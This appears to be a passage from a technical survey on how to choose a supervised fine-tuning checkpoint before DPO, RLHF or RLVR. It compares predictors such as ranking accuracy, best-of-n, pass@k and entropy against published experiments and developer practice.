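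Starting DPO from the fifth epoch of SFT instead of the first raised the score by a relative 34.9%. The best DPO model succeeded on 16.9% of attempts, which puts the one started from the first epoch at about 12.6%. Five epochs of SFT without DPO reached 15.0%, so the extra SFT raised the score more than DPO did. The SFT models also improved with each epoch, so in this study the best-scoring checkpoint was the best start.

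ORPO depended less on the starting point, gaining 14.5% from the longer SFT. It beat DPO when both started from the first SFT epoch but lost to it when they started later. The starting point probably mattered less because ORPO's objective includes the SFT loss, so a model with too little SFT can catch up during the preference stage.

In a much smaller experiment, the starting point hardly mattered. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO reached 89.77% accuracy after three epochs of SFT and 90.05% after nine. They ran each setting once and don't treat the difference as significant. DPO without SFT reached 89.46%. The preferred answer was always the correct label and the rejected one the wrong label, so DPO taught the model almost the same thing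 as SFT, which makes the task a weak test of how the two stages interact in open-ended chat.

### What could reconcile these results

The finding about validation loss is consistent with the vulnerability study. In the multi-epoch runs in the previous section, the loss was usually lowest within about two epochs. If that happened here too, the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have been a worse start than the fifth epoch, as Li, Wu and colleagues would expect. The results here are harder to reconcile with *Zephyr*, where more than one epoch of SFT was harmful when DPO ran for longer.

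One probable explanation is how much the model still had to learn. Qwen3 4B succeeded on only 7.5% of the vulnerability attempts before SFT, which doubled that rate. In general chat, the base model already has most of the knowledge, and SFT mainly teaches it to answer in the right form. After that, further SFT may add little and make the model harder to change.

The source of the preference pairs could matter as much. Li, Yu and Wang sampled eight answers per question from the SFT model and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. With this method, a better SFT model produces better preferred answers, and on hard questions it more often produces the correct answer that a pair needs. UltraFeedback's pairs are the same for every checkpoint, so longer SFT can't improve them and may move the model further from the kind of text they contain.

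The studies also changed different training settings. A smaller learning rate limits how far each step moves the weights, while fewer epochs reduce how often the model sees the examples. The smaller learning rate didn't produce a weaker SFT model, so that result doesn't support stopping SFT while the answers are still improving.

An experiment could separate these explanations by taking checkpoints from one chat run and one vulnerability run, then training each checkpoint once on fixed pairs and once on pairs sampled from the checkpoint itself. If longer SFT helped only with the sampled pairs, the main cause would be the source of the data. If it helped only on the vulnerability task, the main cause would be how much the model had left to learn. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer with fixed chat preferences has some reason to try an early or gently trained checkpoint, and one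 teaching a difficult new skill has some reason to continue SFT.

### Which answer the reference model already prefers

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs where the model gives the better answer at least as much probability as the worse one.

Validation loss can fail to show whether a checkpoint ranks the better of two answers higher, because it is computed without rejected answers. Suppose checkpoint A gives the better answer a log-probability of −100 and the worse one −95, while checkpoint B gives them −110 and −115. A has the lower loss on the better answer, but only B ranks the pair correctly.

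When the reference model has a pair in the wrong order, DPO can make a lot of progress on its loss without correcting it. Let $c$ be the reference model's lead for the worse answer, and $\Delta$ the current model's lead for the better one:

$$c = \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w), \qquad \Delta = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_\theta$ are the log-probabilities that the two models give to an answer.

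The DPO loss for this pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta + c)\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer a log-probability 10 nats (natural-log units) higher than the better answer's, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start $\Delta$ is −10, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. The two answers become equally probable when $\Delta$ reaches zero, where the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.313$. The loss can therefore fall by more than half while the model still gives the worse answer a higher probability.

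A 10-nat lead makes the worse answer about 22,000 times as probable as the better one, but over a 200-token answer it averages only 0.05 nats per token. A difference in length can also produce a lead this large. If the better answer has 20 more tokens and each lowers its log-probability by 0.5 nats, those tokens account for all 10 nats.

| Reference model's lead for the worse answer | Loss at which the order flips, $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss at which the order flips, $\beta = 0.01$ |
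|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.474 |

A smaller $\beta$ puts the flip nearer the starting loss, but the model still has to move by the same number of nats.

DPO's updates on a pair also get weaker as the pair's loss falls. Their strength is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta + c))$, which starts at 0.5 and, in the example, has dropped to 0.27 by the time the order flips. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature satisfaction" for updates that weaken because the model has improved on the reference, even though it still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

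Chen and colleagues observed the consequence in real training when they ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B with a dataset of human preferences and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. By the time the DPO loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked in the wrong order. The loss had fallen mainly because training strengthened the model's preference for the chosen response in pairs it already ranked correctly.

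Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the better answer, ideal DPO or RLHF multiplies the starting checkpoint's odds of the better answer over the worse one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. If the checkpoint favors the worse answer by 10 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, reversing the order requires $\alpha$ to be above 73%. If only 70% of people prefer the better answer, the ideal model would still give the worse one more probability.

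Models often rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. Chen and colleagues found that most preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. *Zephyr*'s final model ranked 42% of one set of pairs correctly, or 54% after dividing each log-probability by the answer's length. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. Even the version trained with SimPO ranked the rejected answer higher on about 45% of pairs, and the base and SFT versions did so more often.

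### How much ranking accuracy can predict

Ranking accuracy takes little compute to measure, because each checkpoint only has to score existing preference pairs, without writing any answers. We can reasonably expect a checkpoint that orders more pairs correctly to be an easier start for DPO, but this is an inference from how DPO works. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

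In one study, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together during DPO while the model was close to its starting weights, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A model can learn to rank other models' answers without learning to write good ones. The answers in a dataset may also be unlike anything the checkpoint would write, in which case how it ranks them is weak evidence of how good its own answers are.

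Ranking accuracy is also only as reliable as the labels. If a label is wrong, the measure counts a correct ranking as an error. Large differences in length between answers can distort the score too, so it makes sense to compute it with and without dividing each answer's log-probability by its length.

Wang and colleagues tried a related measure, the DPO loss with the base model as the reference for every checkpoint. This loss falls as SFT raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, whereas it would be the same for every checkpoint if each were its own reference. They computed it on pairs from AlpacaEval during an SFT run, and a lower loss was associated with a better AlpacaEval result. This is weaker evidence than a test on new prompts would be, because the pairs came from the same benchmark as the result.

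Experiments that change the reference model but keep the same starting weights give better evidence that the reference matters. *sDPO* (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with different references. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO was a better reference than either the SFT model itself or a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. A reference's agreement with preferences therefore seems to matter more than its general ability.

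Yuan and colleagues found something similar with a modified DPO that treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favors the worse answer. Their full method used a reference already trained with SimPO. Replacing it with the ordinary SFT model lowered Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 29.3%. That was still above standard DPO's 24.3%, so changing the loss can recover some of the performance lost to a poor reference.

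These experiments also show that a developer can use different checkpoints for the starting weights and the reference model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) says the field has overlooked the choice of reference model, since almost everyone uses the initial SFT model. A developer could start training from a checkpoint that writes well and take the reference probabilities from another that ranks the pairs well. But if the two differ a lot, training starts far from the reference that DPO uses to measure drift, so this choice needs its own test.

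### Best-of-n sampling as a forecast

Unlike ranking accuracy, which is measured on answers already collected, best-of-n sampling tests what the checkpoint can write. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ answers from the checkpoint, scores them with a reward model, and compares the best score with the median. The median shows the current quality of a typical answer, and the gap between the two scores estimates how much answers could improve if training made the checkpoint's best answers its usual ones.

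*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses best-of-n instead of PPO because PPO can be slow and unstable, and a poor result may come from the PPO training rather than the reward model. Best-of-n is attractive for choosing a checkpoint because it doesn't change any weights. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts produces 8,000 answers per checkpoint, which usually takes far less compute than a full preference-learning stage.

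If the scores for each prompt are roughly normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the median. In this invented example, B has the lower median but more variety.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Best of 16 | 2.35 | 2.86 |

A gives better answers now, but B looks like the better start. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training specialized models, makes the same point about reinforcement learning: a checkpoint with a higher average reward can be a weaker start if its best answers have become worse. It measures this with reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ answers, which extends the idea of pass@k to graded scores. If $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$ are the rewards of $n$ answers in increasing order, then

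$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\ r_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ is the best in a random group of $k$. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, reward@1 is their average, 3.0, and reward@2 is 4.33. One set of samples gives the whole curve. Two checkpoints' curves may cross. In *Thomson*, the model scored higher after DPO than before it at every $k$ tested, so DPO had raised its best answers as well as its average.

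### How far the forecast reaches

Always choosing the best of $n$ answers amounts to using a different model, one that has drifted from the checkpoint. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this drift is limited:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\pi^{(n)}$ is the model that results from choosing the best of $n$ answers. For $n = 16$, the limit is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. The true drift can be much smaller. A checkpoint that always gives the same answer has zero drift, because choosing among identical answers changes nothing.

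The bound connects the estimate to the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for best-of-16 is at most 0.18. If training worked perfectly, checkpoint B could therefore reach an objective of at least $2.86 - 0.18 = 2.68$, compared with at least 2.17 for A. Real training may fall short of these values.

Unless $n$ is very large, best-of-n describes only training that keeps the model fairly close to the checkpoint. The maximum drift it allows grows with the logarithm of $n$, so a drift of 5 nats requires about 400 answers per prompt. The forecast also fits RLHF better than DPO on pairs from other models, because those pairs can teach the checkpoint answers it would almost never sample. Best-of-n may therefore underestimate what DPO can add.

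Errors in the reward model push the estimate in the other direction. The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates, and drawing more answers makes a large error more likely. Suppose A's scores are accurate, but B's answers vary in length and the reward model overrates long ones. If these errors account for 64% of the variance in B's scores and are independent of true quality, only 36% of the apparent gain is real on average. The average quality of B's best-of-16 answers is then 2.18 instead of 2.86, below A's 2.35.

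*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) suggests that this kind of noise may explain why some of its best-of-n results got worse. It also points out that a reward model trained on the SFT model's answers may become less reliable as training changes those answers, so scores from a later stage could contain errors that didn't show up in the best-of-n test. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), weaker reward models agreed less with human scores and led to worse models after training, so a poor reward model can harm both the forecast and the training that follows.

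To check the estimate, people or an independent judge can compare the highest-scoring answer with the median one on a sample of prompts, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the highest-scoring answer 75% of the time for A but only 52% for B, most of B's apparent room for improvement is probably reward-model error. They can also repeat the comparison at $n = 4$ and $n = 64$. If the reward score keeps rising with $n$ but they don't prefer the selected answer more often, further optimization against that reward model is unlikely to improve the answers.

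## What predicts the result when the next stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards?

The most controlled evidence on choosing an SFT checkpoint for later training comes from RLVR, where a program supplies the reward. Researchers have put many checkpoints through the same RLVR stage and scored the final models by exact rules, so judge bias and reward model errors can't affect the comparison. But these rewards measure correctness rather than preference, and most of the studies cover mathematics, code or logic puzzles, so they provide only indirect evidence about a chat model that will go through DPO or RLHF.

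Most of the studies use GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the program usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

### One attempt or 64

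In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the SFT model with the best score is also the best after RLVR, as developers often assume. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and varied the number of SFT examples, the number of passes through them, and whether the examples were short, long or randomly chosen. After GRPO, they measured each model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

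The table shows how well three measurements of the SFT models predicted the models' ranking after RLVR. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
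| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | Not comparable |
| Choice of examples | Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | Not comparable |

Drawing exactly 64 answers would give only a yes or no for each problem, so researchers draw more and use this estimator:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers to a problem and $c$ is how many are correct. The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them include neither correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$, while pass@1 is 0.20. The model's score is the average over all problems. Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@64.

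Pass@64 gives much more weight than pass@1 does to problems that the model solves only occasionally. A problem with a 2% success rate has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@64 of 0.73. If training samples answers in groups of 16, 28% of this problem's groups would contain at least one correct answer that training could reinforce.

Validation loss predicted the models' order after reinforcement learning almost as well when they had been trained on the same data, although it was a poor guide to current quality in the multi-epoch runs described earlier. Both results can hold because a rising loss can reflect less varied outputs, which leave reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives. Loss can't rank models trained on different datasets, because it also reflects how much each dataset differs from the held-out examples.

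Repetition and easy data caused some of the clearest mismatches between SFT scores and scores after RLVR. Mistral's SFT score kept improving for up to four epochs, but its score after RLVR stopped improving after two. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes through half of the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after RLVR. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores quickly because these examples resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to lower scores after RLVR than training on random examples.

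These correlations are uncertain because they come from few models. The first two rows use 16 and 10 SFT models. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and one of 0.95 has an interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The last two rows average the correlations within three groups of similar training budgets, which leaves about four Mistral models per group. A random ranking of four models would be correct one time in 24.

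Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 4B out of these correlations because its SFT versions had such similar final scores. SFT raised its scores substantially, but most versions ended no better after RLVR than the base model did, and some ended worse. The Llama and Mistral models had already been instruction-tuned before this extra SFT, so they may not behave like ordinary base models. Each final score is also the best from several runs and checkpoints, so it is closer to the best a starting point can reach than to its typical result.

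### When longer SFT gives a worse start

In Aphale and Liu (2026), *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, choosing by pass@1 would have selected the worst checkpoint. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints. They ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each, and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are.

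| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RLVR | Entropy before RLVR | Peak pass@10 during RLVR | Pass@10 in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.227 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 came last in both of the right-hand columns. It was 33 points below the best checkpoint in peak score during training and 9 points below the best in the final test. Both columns use the same 40 problems, but with 20 answers per problem during training and 128 in the final test. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint scored higher in the final test than at its recorded peak, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable.

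RLVR also lowered pass@10 from each of these starting points, by 2 to 15 points in the final test. Some loss is unsurprising, because RLVR mainly improves the chance of success on a single attempt. But a loss of 15 points suggests that the RLVR recipe was poorly suited to the later checkpoints, and another recipe might have produced a smaller difference between them.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, did not show the reversal. Its four checkpoints had a pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413. After RLVR, their pass@10 ranged from 0.841 to 0.884, in the same order as before. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint was again the best starting point, but the 5.8-epoch one finished less than a point behind.

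### Why most groups of eight can give no signal

Aphale and Liu explain the difference between the two models by how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $g$ independent answers. All of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^g$ and all are right with probability $p^g$. In both cases, every answer's reward equals the group's average, so no answer becomes more or less probable. The share of groups without a signal is

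$$f(p) = (1-p)^g + p^g$$

With eight answers and a low success rate, $p^8$ is close to zero. Most groups then give no signal if $(1-p)^8$ is greater than one half, which means

$$p < 1 - 2^{-1/8} \approx 0.083$$

| Success rate | Groups of eight without a signal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 18.7% | 19% |
| 41.3% | 1.5% |

Larger groups help, but only in proportion to the extra samples. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the threshold to about 4.2%.

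Applying the formula to an average success rate can underestimate the share of groups without a signal. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others has an average of 20%, for which the formula gives a share of 17%, but the true share is 100%. A low-entropy checkpoint carries this risk because if it gives nearly the same answer every time, its success rate on any one problem is close to zero or one. Because $f$ curves upward, differences between problems can only raise the share above the formula's estimate. Most groups therefore give no signal when the average is below 8.3%, and this can also happen when the average is higher.

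The threshold explains why a model might get stuck at a low success rate, but not how it got there. All five Qwen checkpoints started at 15% or higher. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. Aphale and Liu suggest that near-identical answers weakened the signal, and that weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and leftover optimizer momentum then did further damage. They didn't test these causes separately. They also calculated the share of useless groups from accuracy on test problems instead of counting such groups during training.

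### Comparing different SFT methods

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that pass@k doesn't always predict how models rank after RLVR either. They varied the SFT loss instead of the length of training, then trained every model with the same RLVR on logic puzzles. These are four of their eight results for Qwen3 4B.

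| SFT loss | Pass@1 before RLVR | Pass@8 before RLVR | Pass@1 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.100 | 0.263 | 0.425 |
| Only tokens the model already finds probable | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| Only tokens the model finds improbable | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.388 |
| PEAR, their own method | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.638 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation with the final result is about 0.49 for pass@1 and 0.13 for pass@8. Eight models are too few to show that pass@1 is the better predictor. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a margin of error of around ±11 points for scores near 50%.

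This doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues, because eight attempts reveal fewer rare successes than 64. Zhang and colleagues also report pass@128 for a smaller model, which again doesn't preserve the ranking. But some of those values are lower than the same model's pass@1, which is impossible if both come from the same problems and sampling settings, so the pass@8 results are safer evidence.

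Their explanation concerns what SFT teaches the model to imitate. An example solution may contain a step that works only because of what follows it. If the model would never write that continuation itself, learning the step can lead it into situations it can't handle. PEAR therefore multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

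where $T$ is the solution's length, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the solution, and $\gamma$ is slightly below one. The weight is small when the rest of the solution is much less probable for the student than for its teacher. In practice, the researchers limit both the ratios and the final weights, because a product of hundreds of ratios can become extremely large or small.

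PEAR also improved mathematics results after RLVR. Qwen3 4B averaged 43% accuracy with PEAR and 39% with standard SFT, while Qwen3 8B averaged 41% with PEAR and 35% with standard SFT. Since PEAR doesn't always beat standard SFT before RLVR, a developer who compared the models only at that stage could reject the better method.

### Stopping while the answers still vary

If loss of variety harms later training, a developer could stop SFT before it happens. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, tested this on mathematical reasoning. They measured variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's answers share more word sequences. Checkpoints with the most variety consistently performed better after reinforcement learning than those with the highest SFT score.

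They attribute this to the model drifting too far from the base model, even before it overfits in the usual sense. A version of SFT that limits this drift while training on each token did better still. Their rule is to stop SFT when diversity peaks, which may come after SFT has begun, so the rule isn't a reason to skip SFT.

Other researchers have changed the SFT loss to keep more variety. Chen et al. (2026) added a term that preserves entropy on selected tokens, and average results after reinforcement learning rose by 2.06 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to example tokens that were already probable under the model before SFT. It kept pass@16 higher than similar methods did and improved accuracy after reinforcement learning by up to 9.57 points.

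These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how SFT worked. They still don't isolate variety as the cause, because a loss that keeps the model closer to the original may also preserve knowledge, and that alone could improve the final result.

### When more SFT still helps

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, found that checkpoints kept their ranking after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 1.2 million solutions that included reasoning. They then ran GRPO from the original model and from the checkpoint after each of three epochs, and tested the resulting models on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

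| Start of GRPO | Share of available points after 30 steps |
|---|---|
| No extra SFT | 24.9% |
| After epoch 1 | 43.0% |
| After epoch 2 | 47.1% |
| After epoch 3 | 48.7% |

The checkpoint from the third epoch of SFT scored best both before and after GRPO. SFT had raised its score from 21.7% to 46.7%, so GRPO added only about 2 points. Because GRPO added so little, the ranking of the checkpoints was likely to stay the same. A longer GRPO stage might have changed the ranking, and the olympiad had only six problems.

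*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found no harm from long SFT. After 1,000 steps of SFT, the model hadn't yet learned the reasoning patterns it needed. Results after reinforcement learning rose sharply with 2,000 steps, peaked at around 3,000, and then leveled off. By then the training loss was about 0.05, so a very close fit to the SFT data doesn't always prevent further learning.

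With too little SFT, a model may never produce a complete solution for reinforcement learning to reward. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed this with small models and synthetic tasks. Some checkpoints could carry out every individual step reliably but never combined the steps into a complete solution, and reinforcement learning didn't improve them. After a modest amount of SFT on complete solutions, the models occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then helped substantially.

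The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide from one project to another. Three epochs in the olympiad study meant 3.6 million training examples, while 5.8 epochs in Aphale and Liu's study meant about 29,000. More SFT seems most useful while it is still teaching the model to solve new problems, and most risky when the model is repeating a small dataset. Few of these experiments varied both factors, so this reading is plausible but not established.

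### Pass@k or entropy?

Aphale and Liu's data give only weak support for the claim in their slides that entropy is a better indicator than pass@k. Across 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, the rank correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.69 for entropy and +0.57 for pass@64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation was −0.54 for pass@10 and −0.75 for pass@1, so higher scores on those measures tended to go with worse results.

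All of these correlations are limited by the fact that the researchers varied only the length of SFT, so any quantity that changes steadily during SFT will correlate with the result. The number of epochs predicts the order of the five average peaks perfectly, but entropy doesn't, because the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9- and 2.9-epoch checkpoints but a lower peak. To show that entropy adds information beyond the length of SFT, the researchers would need to compare checkpoints that were trained for equally long but differ in entropy.

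They came close to such a test when they repeated the 5.8-epoch training with label smoothing, which teaches the model to give every token some probability. This raised entropy, and pass@1 rose to 0.600, the highest of any Qwen checkpoint. But pass@10 during RLVR never exceeded 0.214, the lowest peak in the study. The extra entropy probably came from unlikely tokens rather than more ways to solve a problem. The 60% success rate is also far above the 8.3% threshold, so a shortage of mixed groups can't explain why this run began to fail.

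Aphale and Liu propose flagging a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, but this cutoff also has problems. In the seed they used for calibration, it flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the best average in the final test, and passed the 3.8-epoch one, which had the second-worst. They measured entropy only at the start of the answer, where a checkpoint may be very predictable even if its solutions differ later. The measurement needs almost no compute, but the cutoff probably won't transfer to another model or template.

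Pass@64 has the opposite weakness, because it detects successes but hardly reflects how frequent they are. A problem with a 2% success rate has a pass@64 of 0.73, and one with a 50% success rate has almost 1. With groups of eight, only 15% of the groups for the harder problem would give a signal, compared with 99% for the easier one. Pass@64 is also uninformative when the problems are too easy. In the Qwen experiment it ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932, a difference of about 1.4 problems out of 40. Qu adds that many attempts can produce correct answers by luck, especially when there are few possible answers, and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes.

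Pass@k with a large $k$ has stronger support than entropy as a way to rank checkpoints. It worked for two models and for changes in both the amount and the choice of SFT data, while the evidence for entropy as a numerical predictor comes mainly from one small coding model. Entropy is more useful as a warning. A sharp drop in entropy between two checkpoints with nearly equal pass@64 is some reason to prefer the earlier one.

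A short trial of RLVR may be more informative than either measurement. In the Qwen experiment, entropy after ten GRPO steps correlated at +0.82 with the peak, although the objection about training length applies to this result too. Early scores are less reliable, since the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best, according to evidence cited by Kang and colleagues.

### What could carry over to preference learning

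The most general finding is that a checkpoint's current score can poorly predict its result after the next stage. This finding doesn't depend on checkable rewards. The DPO experiments in the previous section suggest the same thing.

The value of variety should carry over best to methods that learn from the checkpoint's own answers, such as RLHF and DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model. It matters less directly for DPO on a fixed dataset of other models' answers. Heavy repetition during SFT might still make the model harder to change in that case, but the RLVR experiments don't test this.

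The 8.3% threshold doesn't apply when a reward model scores the answers. It exists because checkable rewards give two correct answers exactly the same score. A reward model might give them 2.1 and 2.3, so the scores in a group are almost never all equal, and the group almost always provides some signal. That signal may still be poor, because if eight answers are nearly identical, most of the variation in their scores could be error in the reward model.

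Pass@k also needs a definition of a correct answer, which most chat requests don't have. Its closest counterparts, reward@k and best-of-n sampling, depend on a reward model's scores, so the correlations for preference learning would probably be lower than 0.92 to 0.98.

The main experiments by Kang and colleagues, Aphale and Liu, and Ficek and colleagues also differ from ordinary RLHF in using no drift penalty, so their final models could move further from the starting checkpoint. When Aphale and Liu added a small penalty in one seed, the one-epoch checkpoint still beat the 5.8-epoch one, but both did worse than without the penalty.

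The evidence closest to ordinary chat training comes from a small instruction-following experiment by Zhang and colleagues. After GRPO, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.7% on IFEval if SFT had used PEAR and 37.3% if SFT had used the standard loss. On IFBench, the scores were 29.6% and 16.7%. Preparing a model for the next stage can therefore help outside mathematics and puzzles, but a program still computed the rewards in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues leave learned reward models to future work, and Kang and colleagues do the same for DPO.

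## How do developers choose a checkpoint, and what procedure does the evidence favour?

InstructGPT chose its SFT model by reward-model score, and LIMA picked checkpoints by hand. More recent open projects combine running test suites, reading answers and doing trial runs of preference learning.

### Separate tests for decisions and for the final report

For Tülu 3 (2024), Lambert and colleagues divided their tests into development and unseen groups. They used the development tests to choose data, training methods and settings, and looked at the unseen tests only after making those decisions. The two groups cover similar skills. For instruction following, for example, IFEval was a development test and a set of new instruction types was an unseen test.

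Luck in the selection doesn't inflate scores on the unseen tests, just as it doesn't inflate a chosen checkpoint's scores on fresh prompts. This matters because Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with several random seeds and kept the best run for each model size. The unseen tests also show whether a change helps only on the development tests.

A test is no longer unseen once a team uses it to make decisions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was in Tülu 3's unseen group. A year later, Ettinger and colleagues included it in the suite they used to select checkpoints for Olmo 3, though they still treated IFBench as unseen.

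### How the Olmo team chose its SFT model

Developers can average the weights of several models instead of choosing one. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, did this for their base models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they ran the last phase of training three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. They then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the base models.

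For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues extended the averaging to SFT. They limited SFT to two epochs to avoid overfitting and varied the learning rate. They used their test suite to find the best candidates, then gave each one a "vibe test", asking it a series of questions and reading the answers. The final SFT model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates.

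Reading answers can reveal faults that no test covers, but it also lets the reader's taste affect the choice.

The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates in parallel, with each run taking 36 hours on 256 GPUs. The four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Evaluation, merging and final checks took another 12 hours.

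The team developed its preference data on an earlier SFT checkpoint, a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 51.9 on nine tests. After DPO, its average ranged from 55.4 to 60.4 depending on the preference data. A trial of DPO can therefore mislead developers if it uses different preference data from the real run.

### Trying the next stage from more than one start

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether RLVR should start from the SFT model or the DPO model. They ran 1,000 steps from each 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged the scores on ten tests.

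| Starting point | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| DPO model | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The DPO model was the better starting point on average, although the SFT model finished slightly ahead on two of the ten tests. These are single runs, and the DPO model had received an extra stage of training, so the result is stronger evidence for including DPO than for any rule for choosing between SFT checkpoints. The DPO model had higher pass@k on competition mathematics for every $k$ up to 32 despite its lower entropy, so choosing the model with higher entropy, without considering other measures, would have picked the worse starting point.

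For the Instruct model, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better when people read its answers. The team then chose the final model based on average score, answer length and another reading of the answers.

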